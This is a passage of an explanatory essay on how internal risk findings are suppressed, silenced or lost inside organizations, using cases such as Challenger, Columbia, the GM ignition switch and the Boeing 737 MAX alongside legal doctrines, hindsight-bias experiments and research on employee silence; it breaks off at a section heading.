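# Deliberate suppression and organizational silence in the handling of internal risk findings

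## How a warning inside an organization fails to reach those who could act

Organizations that build or run dangerous things often learn of a danger before anyone outside does. A technician measures something odd, or an engineer notices the same fault in a series of accident files. A *risk finding* is such evidence, or a reasoned warning based on it, that comes from inside the organization and indicates that its product or operation may cause serious harm. After a disaster, investigators sometimes discover that someone had a risk finding hours or years earlier, but that the people who could have halted the product or the flight heard of it too late or not at all.

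The everyday word "cover-up" fits only some of these cases. In *deliberate suppression*, someone who knows of a risk finding acts to keep it from people entitled to know; a *cover-up* is suppression that the leadership directs. A finding can also disappear without anyone hiding it. In *organizational silence*, staff widely withhold their concerns because they think speaking up is useless or, as Morrison and Milliken put it in *Sounds of Silence*, would bring repercussions. In a *failure of escalation*, someone voices the concern, but it does not reach a person or body with the power to act on it. In the *normalization of deviance*, a phrase that the sociologist Diane Vaughan popularized, a group gradually comes to accept as safe what was originally a fault by its own standards.

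### The cases

Four industrial disasters left extensive records of these differences. On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight after a joint in one of its booster rockets failed to seal, and all seven people aboard died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident investigated and faulted both the joint and the decision to launch.

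In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven crew members. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gave the organizational causes as much weight as the foam, according to its summary, which Spaceflight Now reprinted.

In 2002, General Motors (GM) began producing an ignition switch that could slip out of the "Run" position while the car was moving, stalling it and disabling its front airbags. GM did not recall the cars until 2014, and its compensation fund linked the switch to 124 deaths, according to Claims Journal's *GM Issued Less Than $600M in Settlements for Defective Ignition Switch Suits* (2015). Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, investigated for the company. The U.S. Department of Justice published its own case in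 September 2015 in *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*. At the time, GM acknowledged 15 deaths.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. The pilots were unfamiliar with Boeing's changes to a flight-control system called MCAS, and this caused the crashes, according to the federal appeals court's summary in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (5th Cir. 2026). The Justice Department investigated for two years. After a separate 18-month inquiry, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions, its managers' lack of transparency and weak supervision by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

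The board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. OpenAI (2023) said the board did so because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Four days later, the company decided to rehire him. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal and, according to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, attributed it to a loss of trust and concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

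### The path of a finding

Most large organizations have a route for bad news, formal or informal. The person who finds the problem tells a manager. The manager decides whether it deserves other people's time and, if so, takes it to a review committee, which weighs it against everything else on the agenda. The committee passes what it cannot settle to the chief executive, who reports to the board of directors. Outside the company, the regulator and then the public depend on what the company files and announces.

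As a warning moves up an organization, it reaches people with more power to act but loses detail on the way. The engineer who has seen the temperature curve cannot stop a shipment. A director can help to dismiss the chief executive but has probably never seen a temperature curve. Everyone in between has to shorten the message because nobody at the top could read all of it, and each of them can drop the warning by accident or remove it deliberately.

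NASA had a written chain of review for each shuttle launch. Contractors first certified in writing that their hardware was ready (Level IV). Project managers at NASA's centers reviewed the hardware next (Level III), followed by the shuttle program manager in Houston (Level II), and the associate administrator for space flight held the final review about two weeks before launch (Level I). On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F. Their managers reversed that advice the same night, over the objections of at least two engineers. Stanley Reinartz, a Level III manager who took part in the discussion by telephone, confirmed to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he had decided not to raise the matter to Level II. The commission concluded that those who approved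 the launch did not know about the original advice or the engineers' continuing opposition, and that they would very probably have waited if they had known all the facts.

Organizations usually also have safety staff who can take a warning past the managers. NASA had such staff, but the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident noted with some surprise that no one thought to invite any of them to the call the night before the launch.

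### Four questions

Wherever on the route a finding stopped, four questions help to sort out what happened:

1. Did anyone believe there was a danger?
2. Did they say so?
3. Did it reach someone with power to act?
4. Did someone who knew stop it so that others would not know?

| | Believed in a danger? | Said so? | Reached someone with power? | Stopped so that others would not know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
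| Normalization of deviance | Not any more | Only as routine data | The data perhaps, without alarm | No |
| Organizational silence | Yes, often many people | No, or only to each other | No | No |
| Failure of escalation | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Deliberate suppression | Yes | Often | Not the people entitled to it | Yes |

Suppose a company makes battery packs for electric bicycles, and its own standard limits cells to 60°C while charging. A test engineer charges forty packs, sees three exceed 75°C, and writes a one-page memo. The company ships the packs anyway. Eight months later, one catches fire in a hallway at night and kills two people.

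With normalization of deviance, a whole company can have access to a warning without anyone, including its author, recognizing it as one. Suppose a battery pack reached 63°C two years ago, nothing burned, and the team signed an exception. When the next model reached 68°C, the team cited that exception. The engineer therefore titles her memo "known behaviour", the review committee spends half a minute on the figure, and the chief executive could find it in an appendix.

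Organizational silence occurs when employees recognize a risk but don't report it to anyone who could act. Suppose the engineer believes that the packs will start fires. Last year a colleague delayed a launch over a bad connector and was reassigned to testing cardboard packaging, so she doesn't send her memo. Two technicians who watched the same three packs agree over lunch that what they saw is frightening, but they tell no one else.

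A warning can fail to reach those who could act even when everyone does roughly what their job requires. Suppose an employee sends her manager a memo about a risk she has found. He agrees with her and forwards it to the review committee, whose secretary has to fit thirty-one items on a slide and writes "thermal margin, three units, follow up". The committee can order more tests, but only the chief executive can stop a shipment, and he sees only the items that the committee has finished with. The follow-up is due a month after the launch, so the warning doesn't reach him in time.

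In the last version, the manager reads the memo, realizes that the committee would delay the launch, and asks the engineer to take the three packs out of the results. He then tells the committee that every pack stayed under the limit. He has suppressed the finding, and if the chief executive had told him to do it, it would be a company cover-up.

The minutes of the board of directors look alike in all four versions because the directors never discuss the battery. The harm is also identical each time, and it is what makes people want a culprit. An inquiry starts from the fact that the board did not know, but neither that fact nor the harm is enough to identify which kind of failure took place.

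A failure of escalation can look the same as suppression. A committee's secretary might leave the temperatures off a slide because the slide is full, or because she expects the chief executive to stop the launch if he sees them. Only the second is suppression, but her purpose would be hard to prove. One rough test for telling silence from suppression is to ask how the person would feel if the boss learned of the risk some other way. An engineer who left her warning memo in her drafts folder would be relieved, while a manager who doctored the results would not.

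Two other outcomes fall outside the table. If nobody saw a danger and the reading wasn't a fault under any standard, the hazard was undiscovered. If the warning reached the chief executive intact and he shipped the packs anyway, he made a decision, perhaps a terrible one, but nobody withheld anything from him.

### When the type changes

A single case rarely involves only one kind of failure. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that managers at NASA and its contractor first failed to recognize the problem with the shuttle's joint, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable flight risk. This was normalization. On the evening before the launch, however, several engineers believed the joint was dangerous and said so at length, and the failure then was in escalating their warning.

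Beliefs about the danger changed more sharply at General Motors. GM's engineers knew in 2004 and 2005 that the ignition switch made cars stall. Valukas (2014) told the Senate in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* that they did not regard a stall as a safety problem, and that the engineers investigating the Cobalt, one of the affected models, did not understand that the airbags would fail once the key had turned. By the spring of 2012, GM personnel had connected the switch with the airbags and with several deaths, and supervisors and company lawyers knew it too. The company had five days to report a safety defect to the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, but took about 20 months. In the meantime, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, staff kept the investigation "offline", outside the normal recall process, and at least twice gave the regulator misleading presentations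 about how promptly GM dealt with safety defects.

Whether an act counts as silence or suppression can also depend on who was not told. In the battery company, technicians who are afraid to tell the chief executive about the three hot packs might, on the same afternoon, delete them from the file that goes to the regulator. They are then silent towards their superiors while suppressing a finding that the regulator should have received. The same fear can explain both acts, since the chief executive could learn about the packs from the regulator.

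A similar split seems to have existed at GM. Valukas found that while staff were withholding the defect from the regulator, the company's top executives, including Mary Barra, who became chief executive, did not know of it until December 2013. *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (MPR News, 2014) reports this finding and the doubts of Laura Christian, whose daughter died in a Cobalt. The directors never received the internal reports on the switch either, according to an anonymous source in a Wall Street Journal story cited in *GM board launches formal probe after recall debacle* (Huddleston, 2014). Neither account establishes whether the finding failed to reach the top because staff were afraid or because the committees lost track of it.

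Asking the four questions separately for each audience also shows that a company can conceal a danger from its regulator without its leaders having directed the concealment. DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report* reports Barra's statement that Valukas had found no conspiracy to cover up the facts. GM's admission fifteen months later that it had failed to disclose the defect to its regulator does not contradict that statement.

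### Why the label matters

Blame depends on whether people deliberately suppressed a warning or the organization stayed silent without anyone intending to hide it. GM's faulty switch was in cars for more than a decade, but federal prosecutors charged the company with concealment only from the spring of 2012, when its staff knew what the problem was. GM forfeited $900 million for that period. The record of the earlier years shows bad engineering judgment and a great deal of committee work, for which it is harder to blame anyone. Vaughan began studying Challenger as a case of misconduct, expecting to find "amoral, calculating managers". As she recalled in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the archives convinced her that the launch was a mistake produced by the organization's ordinary way of working. If she is right, punishing the managers would have meant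 punishing people who sincerely thought the shuttle was fit to fly.

Labeling a failure wrongly does the most practical damage when the organization tries to fix it. An anonymous hotline is a sensible answer to silence, but it would go unused in the version of the battery story where nobody is worried. That company needs an outsider who still takes the 60°C figure literally. GM dismissed 15 employees after the Valukas report, according to *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), in the newsletter of NAFUSA, an association of former federal prosecutors. Dismissals remove people who hid or neglected something, but they do not shorten a warning's path through the committees.

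How a failure is labeled also affects how far to believe the organization's other statements. In June 2005 GM assured the public that the switch posed no safety concern. The engineers responsible had reached that conclusion, so the assurance was wrong but apparently sincere, and a careful reader had reason to doubt GM's judgment. From 2012 GM left the assurance uncorrected while dealers sold used cars with the switch under GM's safety certification, and by then the reader had reason to doubt its honesty. Where deviance has become normal, the measurements may still be sound, but the judgment that the risk is acceptable needs checking. In a silent organization, a manager who reports that nobody has raised a concern is telling the truth, but this is weak evidence that no problem exists. After a suppression, an outsider has to check the measurements and everything else that came from the same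 people.

Former OpenAI directors described this last problem under oath in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Helen Toner testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. A launch is not itself a risk finding, and an executive might not report it because he considers it minor. But Tasha McCauley, who had also voted to remove chief executive Sam Altman, described "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported, and a director with such doubts cannot rely on what the chief executive says about safety either. The verdict did not settle whether those doubts were fair, because the jury rejected Musk's claims as filed too late and did not rule on their merits, Goldman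 (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

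## What makes withholding deliberate, and how it can be shown

Anyone who accuses a manager of deliberate suppression is making four claims: the manager knew of the risk finding, someone else was entitled to hear of it, the manager kept it from them by acting or choosing not to act, and the manager meant them not to know. Suppression is much harder to prove than to suspect because the first and last claims concern the manager's state of mind.

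### The four conditions

The battery company manager who had the three hot packs taken out of the results meets all four conditions. Removing a condition is the easiest way to see what it does.

Withholding is deliberate only if the person knew of the finding, though he need not have agreed with it. Suppose a manager clears old files off a shared drive and deletes an engineer's unopened memo without knowing what it found. The committee remains uninformed, but the company has lost a record by accident, and better backups would do more to prevent that than replacing the manager.

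Withholding a finding counts as suppression only if someone else had a claim to know it. A company that keeps its test results from a competitor is keeping a secret, but it isn't suppressing anything. A claim to know can come from a statute, such as the one that obliged GM to report safety defects, from directors' legal duties, from a company's own procedures, or from a direct question that someone has promised to answer honestly. Written rules can't be the only source, because a company could then avoid suppression simply by abolishing its reporting procedures. Even without a written rule, whoever decides whether a product ships has a claim to evidence that it catches fire. It is harder to say what customers have a claim to know, because they bear the danger, but a company that sent them every odd measurement would make the serious ones hard to notice. Two people can therefore agree on every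 fact of a case and still disagree about whether the company suppressed anything, because they disagree about what it owed the public.

Deliberate withholding requires an act or a chosen omission. A manager who hopes the committee will skip page 40, but leaves the temperatures on it, has hidden nothing. If he deletes the figures and the engineer emails them to the committee herself, he has attempted suppression and failed. An omission counts when it was his job to pass the finding on and he decided not to, but not when he forgot.

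Without the aim of keeping someone ignorant, the definition of deliberate withholding would also cover the secretary who cuts the temperatures because her slide is full and the frightened engineer who leaves her memo in the drafts folder. Both know that someone above them would want the information, but neither needs the chief executive to stay ignorant. The manager does, because his launch date depends on it. He may bear nobody any ill will, but he still intends the chief executive's ignorance, because it is his means of getting the launch and people intend their means as well as their ends. The engineer's silence also keeps the chief executive ignorant, but as a side effect of protecting herself.

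A person who withholds a finding out of fear can still be suppressing it. If the engineer caused the overheating herself by wiring the packs wrongly, and hides the results so that her boss won't find out, then she depends on his ignorance too, and she has suppressed a finding even though she is junior and frightened.

### Borderline cases

A manager tells his staff to stop putting safety concerns in writing and to tell him in person instead. He may have a decent reason, since a half-checked guess in an email can look like a conclusion when a lawyer reads it years later. Whether he is suppressing the concerns depends mostly on what he does once he hears them. If he takes them to the committee the same week, the committee has lost nothing, but if he tells no one, the ban on writing has helped him hide them. Inspectors and courts, however, come later and have to rely mostly on what somebody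 wrote down. A manager who tells his superiors everything, but bans written records so that no inspector will find them, has still suppressed the finding by keeping it from a regulator entitled to those records.

A sincere judgement that the risk is acceptable is sometimes a complete defence, but it doesn't excuse leaving out a fact to avoid other people's objections. Suppose the head of engineering reads the memo and concludes that 75°C is harmless in these cells. If he tells the committee that three packs exceeded 75°C and that he considers this safe, he has withheld nothing. Even if he is badly wrong and two people die as a result, the committee could have overruled him. If he leaves out the number because he expects the committee to make a fuss about it, his sincerity is no defence, because he has deliberately withheld what the committee needed to check his judgement.

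A false assurance can also come from carelessness. Suppose a spokeswoman tells a customer that no pack has ever exceeded the limit. She hasn't checked, but she assumes somebody would have mentioned it. The customer stops asking questions, as he would have if she had lied, but she wasn't hiding a finding. U.S. law also distinguishes between degrees of carelessness. Under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud on the federal government, a company acts "knowingly" if it actually knows that its claim is false, deliberately avoids the truth or recklessly disregards it. The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010) explains that Congress meant to exclude honest mistakes and mere negligence, and describes recklessness as a kind of aggravated gross negligence. So a sufficiently reckless speaker can be liable for fraud without having suppressed anything.

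A company that withholds a security flaw does so deliberately, and may be justified. Suppose an employee discovers that a stranger with a phone can switch off the packs' temperature cut-out. The company tells its engineers, its chief executive and the regulator, but says nothing in public for six weeks while it writes a fix. It wants to keep the flaw from attackers, who have no claim to know about it. Customers do have a claim, but the company can't publish the flaw to them without also revealing it to attackers. This justifies only a delay, and only in releasing the details. If customers could protect themselves by unplugging the packs at night, the company can tell them to do so without explaining why. If a year passes and the company is still selling the packs but has stopped working on the fix, it is hiding the flaw from its customers.

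### The executive who does not ask

Courts have long refused to excuse people for not knowing what they took care not to ask about, so an executive who avoids asking may not escape under the first condition. The leading modern statement of this principle is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in a patent case, *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011).

SEB, a French company, had patented a fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer with an order from one of SEB's American competitors, bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except the cosmetic features. Pentalpha's chief executive, who held numerous U.S. patents, knew that fryers made for foreign markets usually carried no U.S. patent markings. The company then hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents, but did not tell him that the design was a copy. The lawyer missed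 SEB's patent and wrote a favourable opinion. Pentalpha could be liable only if it had known that it was encouraging infringement, and SEB had no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew of the patent before SEB sued the American competitor.

The court held that *wilful blindness* would suffice instead if a person believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The lower court had required only deliberate indifference to a known risk. The justices found that test too loose on both points, because a merely reckless person also knows of a serious risk, and indifference takes no effort. Negligence requires even less, since a negligent person should have known of the risk but did not. The justices still upheld the verdict. They could imagine no reason for withholding the information from the lawyer except to manufacture "plausible deniability".

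Suppose two executives at the battery company both sign a safety declaration without reading the memo. One is busy and incurious. The other has heard in the corridor that some packs ran very hot, thinks they will probably catch fire, and cancels the engineer's briefing so that he can sign with a clear conscience. Under the test, only the second is wilfully blind. He is withholding the memo's contents from the regulator and the board, whom he would have had to tell if he had attended the briefing. His wilful blindness takes the place of knowledge in the first condition, and cancelling the briefing counts as the act.

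Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented. He wrote that wilful blindness is not knowledge, and that a person can think something highly probable and still conclude that it isn't so. He also doubted that people who are wilfully blind are always as guilty as those who know, and compared a lawyer who knowingly arranges perjury with one who avoids learning that his client is lying. He thought the doctrine unnecessary because a jury can often treat a person's efforts to avoid confirmation as evidence that he already knew. For the executive who cancelled the briefing, Kennedy's approach and the majority's would usually give the same result. The results differ for an executive who thinks a fire highly probable, cancels the briefing, and still concludes that the packs are fine. He meets the majority's two requirements as worded, but Kennedy would not say that he knew. He would also lack knowledge under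 the Model Penal Code, an influential model statute that the majority cited, because its definition excludes anyone who actually believes that the fact does not exist.

Executives seldom maintain wilful blindness alone, since somebody has to stop telling them things. *Concerted Ignorance* (Katz, 1979) examines how cover-ups begin and persist in large organizations. It describes co-workers negotiating what they will know about each other's performance, so the person who doesn't know is rarely just passive and deferential. This makes wilful blindness harder to detect from outside, because an executive whose staff have all learned what not to bring up doesn't need to cancel a briefing.

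### Knowledge in pieces

Large organizations also pose the opposite problem, in which the organization has all the facts but no one person has put them together. The engineer knows that three packs overheated, a buyer knows that the cells come from a new supplier, and the complaints desk has a letter about smoke. It is then unclear whether the company knows that its packs are dangerous.

The First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987) is the best-known ruling that a company can know something even when no single employee knows all of it. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer named James McDonough withdrew more than $10,000 in cash from one branch by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. Banks had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000, but the Bank of New England reported none of these until a grand jury subpoenaed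 it. The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew on the job, a doctrine called *collective knowledge*. If employee A knew one part of the reporting rule, B a second part and C a third, then the bank knew the whole rule. The bank objected that this amounted to convicting it for poor internal communications. The appeals court replied that corporations routinely divide up knowledge, and that the instruction was "not only proper but necessary".

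Besides knowledge, the jury had to find that the bank had broken the rule wilfully. The judge said this required either an employee who deliberately failed to file a report or "flagrant organizational indifference" to the rule. The prosecution had evidence of both. A former teller testified that a head teller had once decided not to report McDonough because he was "a good customer", and staff who suspected that he was a bookmaker had not bothered to ask whether his withdrawals were reportable. The verdicts still seem odd together, because the jury convicted the bank on 31 counts but acquitted McDonough and the two head tellers whom prosecutors had charged individually.

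Later courts have been unwilling to go further and infer a guilty intention by combining what different employees innocently knew. Science Applications International Corporation advised the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactively contaminated materials while also working for companies in that business, despite having certified that it had no such conflicts of interest. The trial judge told jurors to pool the knowledge of all the company's employees, and they found that it had defrauded the government. The D.C. Circuit threw out the fraud finding and ordered a new trial, but let stand a separate $78 award for breach of contract. Under the judge's instruction, the jury could have found fraud even if no single person knew about both the advisory contract and the other clients, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. The court agreed with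 another court that such a theory pieces together "scraps of 'innocent' knowledge".

The court said that a plaintiff may establish deliberate ignorance or recklessness by proving that a contractor's structure prevented it from learning that its claims were false. Companies therefore can't count on avoiding liability by keeping their departments from talking to each other. The judges also distinguished the Bank of New England case, where guilt had depended on the wrongful intent of particular employees.

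*Jackson v. Abernathy*, a 2020 ruling by the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, applied a similar limit in a case about a surgical gown. Shareholders accused Kimberly-Clark and another manufacturer of lying about how well the gown protected doctors from infection. Three employees had testified in a related case that the gown's failures in testing were well known inside the companies. One of them had prepared documents on the failures for senior executives and said that the chief executive had received them, but later explained that he had only assumed so. The court found no "connective tissue" between what the three employees knew and what the companies had told investors. It also found that the employees' own state of mind could not supply the fraudulent intent, because they were the people who had raised the alarm.

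These cases concern different statutes and different stages of a lawsuit, so they don't establish a single rule. They do suggest a way to classify failures inside an organization. Combining what employees knew can show that the organization had the information and could have acted on it, but not that anyone hid it. The engineer, the buyer and the complaints desk may all have done their jobs, in which case the fault lies in how the company brings its information together. The two official accounts of GM's case, by Valukas and by the Justice Department, raise the same issue on a much larger scale.

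### Inferring intent

Direct evidence of a state of mind is rare, so courts infer it from circumstances, as the D.C. Circuit (2009) explained in the government's case against Philip Morris and other cigarette makers. The companies complained that the trial judge had found them liable on a theory of "collective intent", without finding that any individual meant to deceive. The appeals court agreed that liability depends on the state of mind of the people who "made, ordered, or approved" a false statement, but it found plenty of evidence about those people.

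Some of the evidence was direct. In 1971 Joseph Cullman, the president of Philip Morris, denied on television that smoking endangered pregnant women or their babies, although his own vice president for research had told him otherwise two years earlier. More often the court relied on a sequence in which company scientists established a fact, the company acknowledged it in internal memoranda, and a senior officer then told the public the opposite. A court may infer from this that the officer meant to deceive, even without proof that he read the memoranda. R.J. Reynolds scientists stated that carcinogens in cigarettes were "now well established", and 28 years later the company called the link with disease "an open controversy" in a press release. In a document that came close to a confession, the public relations chief of the industry's trade association wrote to its president that their position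 might lead to a finding that they were making false or misleading statements.

The inference is strong because the knowledge was widespread and concerned the companies' entire business. It weakens quickly when either condition is missing. The shareholders in the surgical gown case argued that senior officers must have known about the failures because the gown was a "key product", but the judges dismissed this as a bare assertion.

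### Why the outcome misleads

Investigators usually arrive after the harm has occurred, when the warning looks much clearer than it did at the time. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*. People who know the outcome overestimate how likely it was beforehand and how easily others could have foreseen it.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested the effect of hindsight on 76 Stanford undergraduates. The students watched slides and listened to about half an hour of testimony on whether the city of Duluth should pay someone to staff a drawbridge through the winter, in case ice or debris jammed under it and caused a flood. An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so hiring one was worthwhile if the yearly chance of a flood exceeded 10%. One group decided in advance, at a planning hearing. The others heard practically the same evidence,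 from the same actors, at a trial held after the city had saved the money and a flood had followed. The judge told them to use only the information available when the city made its choice.

In the planning hearing, 6 of 25 students (24%) would have hired the operator. At the trial, 29 of 51 (57%) said that the city should have done so. About half of the trial group had heard the judge warn them about hindsight and ask them to imagine other ways events might have gone. The warning made almost no difference to whether they held the city liable (56% with it, 58% without). More than two decades later, Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, reported more promising results for a pre-jury instruction, so the bias may be somewhat easier to reduce than the trial result suggests.

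The experiment has limits. The students judged alone, without a jury's deliberation, and a trial may put people in a mood to blame someone. Kamin and Rachlinski also point out that the planning group might have been the one in error, if people underestimate dangers that haven't happened yet. But according to The Jury Expert, a second experiment, by Hastie and colleagues, found a gap of similar size when it asked about a railroad that kept running despite an order to stop. Among participants who judged the company after a toxic crash, 67% called it negligent, while only 33% of those who judged beforehand would have kept it from operating.

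Both experiments measured judgements of negligence. Judging suppression also requires deciding what the manager knew, and hindsight probably distorts that too. Once the danger seems obvious, people can conclude that he must have known about it and was hiding it by saying nothing, even without any evidence of what he knew.

An investigator can still use outcomes as evidence. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, treats the outcome as potential evidence of how likely a harm was and how well somebody decided, and criticizes courts for handling such evidence in a "scattershot fashion". A single burnt battery pack is weak evidence of how likely fires were, but if one pack in fifty burns within a year, the danger was probably large enough for a competent test to find. The investigator can then fairly ask what happened to the tests.

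### An illustration with numbers

Investigators can use Bayes' rule to weigh each piece of evidence. They start with the odds that a finding was suppressed and multiply them by the probability of the evidence if it was suppressed, divided by the probability of the evidence if it was not. The figures that follow are invented and are based on only two possible explanations, suppression and silence.

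Imagine 100 companies whose boards never heard of a danger that someone lower down had noticed. In 20 of them someone suppressed the finding, and in the other 80 the staff kept quiet, so the prior probability of suppression is 20%. An investigator finds no written record where she would expect one. Suppose the record is missing in 80% of suppressions, but also in 50% of silences, because people who are afraid to speak don't write much either. She then learns that an official gave a specific false assurance, for example that every pack had stayed below 60°C. Suppose this happens in 50% of suppressions and 5% of silences.

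| | Suppression | Silence | Probability of suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| No written record | 16 | 40 | 29% |
| Specific false assurance as well | 8 | 2 | 80% |

The missing record is weaker evidence than most people would expect. It is only 1.6 times as likely under suppression as under silence (80% versus 50%), so it moves the odds of suppression from 1 to 4 up to 1 to 2.5. The false assurance is 10 times as likely under suppression and accounts for nearly all of the increase in the odds. It has to be specific, though, because officials at almost every company, honest or not, say that their products are safe. If 90% of suppressing companies and 80% of silent ones said so, hearing it would raise the probability of suppression from 29% to just 31%.

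The table has no row for the fire. If a fire is equally likely whether someone hid the warning or everyone kept quiet, its ratio is 1 and it should not change the estimate. Hindsight affects the result through the starting estimate. An investigator who starts with a 50% probability of deliberate suppression, because two people are dead and somebody must have known, will end at 94%, while one who starts at 5% will end at 46% on the same evidence.

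Multiplying the ratios also assumes that, among companies of the same kind, a missing record makes a false assurance neither more nor less likely. This could easily be wrong, because an official with no record to check is more likely to say something false by accident. If all the false assurances in silent companies come from those without records, the overall rate in silent companies is still 5%, but the 40 in the middle row produce 4 false assurances instead of the 2 in the table, and the probability of suppression falls from 80% to 67%. If instead the people who destroy records are also the ones who lie about them, so that all 10 false assurances in suppressing companies come from the 16 without records, the probability rises from 80% to 83%. An investigator can often find out which is the case by asking the official what he looked at before he gave the assurance.

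## Organizational silence and the Columbia foam strike

In the hypothetical illustration above, staff kept quiet at 80 of the 100 companies. Interviews and surveys suggest that this kind of silence is common in real organizations too, and an influential theory explains how it develops. The loss of the space shuttle Columbia is a hard test for the theory because researchers have cited the disaster as an example of silence, yet the official investigation found that several engineers spoke up.

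### How silence takes hold

In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) try to explain why most people in an organization may withhold what they know about its problems, including people nobody has threatened. Their explanation starts with the managers.

Managers, like most people, dislike hearing that they have made a mistake. Criticism from a subordinate is especially unwelcome because it can threaten their authority, and they can easily dismiss it as ill-informed. They may also believe, without ever saying so, that employees are self-interested and need watching, that management knows best about most important matters, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organization.

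Because of these attitudes, a few people at the top make the decisions, and the organization has no regular procedure for sending criticism upward. From day to day, managers don't ask what is going wrong, and they react badly when somebody tells them.

Employees then work out together what this means. Suppose an engineer sees a colleague lose a good assignment after complaining and tells three friends. Four people now think complaining is dangerous, though only one of them saw it happen. Morrison and Milliken call the result a *climate of silence*, a widely shared belief that speaking up about problems is futile or dangerous. New employees can pick up this belief in their first month, even if they have never clashed with a manager.

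A climate of silence can sustain itself. Managers who hear no complaints may take the silence for agreement. Employees who have given up on improving anything may do the minimum, which makes them look as self-interested as their managers assumed.

### What employees report

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees for 25 to 45 minutes each. They recruited them from four part-time MBA classes, with a raffle for a restaurant voucher as an incentive. Of the 40, 34 (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an issue with their bosses although they thought it important. Only about half were generally comfortable speaking up where they worked. The interviewees feared or expected five main consequences:

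| Expected consequence of speaking up | Employees who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Others would see them as a troublemaker, tattletale or complainer | 12 (30%) |
| It would damage a relationship they relied on | 11 (27.5%) |
| It would make no difference | 10 (25%) |
| They would lose their job or a promotion, or suffer some other punishment | 9 (22.5%) |
| It would hurt or embarrass someone else | 8 (20%) |

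The counts for each reason and the next differ by only one person, so another 40 employees could easily have produced a different order. Still, outright punishment seems to be only one worry among several. Many interviewees also mentioned their circumstances, such as their own inexperience or low rank (32.5%) or an organization that was closed to criticism from below (30%).

The study's best support for the collective part of the theory is that 26 of the 34 said their co-workers knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it, though this relies on the interviewees' accounts of how their colleagues felt. The issues were also quite unlike damage to a shuttle's wing. The most common was the poor performance of a colleague or boss, including a consultant who went to the opera for three hours during the working day. Problems with the organization's processes and unfair pay came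 next, and none of the main categories was physical danger. People may be more willing to speak when lives are at stake, or less willing because the accusation is more serious, and we can't tell which from these interviews.

Morrison and Milliken also report the 85% figure in their shorter account of the theory, but it apparently comes from the same interviews, so it isn't independent confirmation. They also cite an Industry Week survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged people to express opinions openly.

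Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan later tried to isolate the causes of silence with a laboratory experiment, a survey of health-care workers and a survey across many industries. In *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*, Morrison and See report that people who felt they had little power were more likely to withhold what they knew, but much less so if they regarded their supervisor as open to input. The experiment is useful because a survey taken at one moment can't show whether feeling powerless makes people keep quiet or keeping quiet makes them feel powerless.

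Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, argue that speaking up and withholding concerns are largely independent. They combined the results of 162 papers and then followed employees for six months, according to Psych Safety's summary of the study, which has the same title. How much employees spoke up depended more on whether they thought it would have an effect, while how much they withheld depended more on whether they felt safe. The theory of organizational silence treats the beliefs that speaking up is futile and that it is dangerous as parts of one climate, but these results suggest that the two beliefs have somewhat different effects. They also mean that a person can raise one concern and withhold another in the same week.

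Research on employee voice and silence has grown quickly. Psych Safety's *Employee Voice and Silence* summarizes a 2023 review by Morrison, which found 158 papers from 2014 to 2021 in leading journals alone. The review defines voice as informal, discretionary upward communication aimed at improvement. This definition excludes much of what happens after an accident in a shuttle's first two minutes, because reporting a hazard is then part of the job. Researchers also don't agree that fear is the main motive for silence. SIOP, the professional society for industrial and organizational psychology, cites some evidence that apathy is more common.

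Much of this evidence is self-reported. An employee who stayed silent can report that she thought speaking up was dangerous, but she can't know whether it was, or whether her boss would have acted. She may also prefer to remember being afraid rather than not caring. Interviews will also miss a danger that a whole group has come to regard as normal, because no one in the group still has a concern to withhold. The records of Columbia's last flight have fewer of these problems because they include e-mails, logs and meeting transcripts from the sixteen days of the flight.

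### Three requests for pictures

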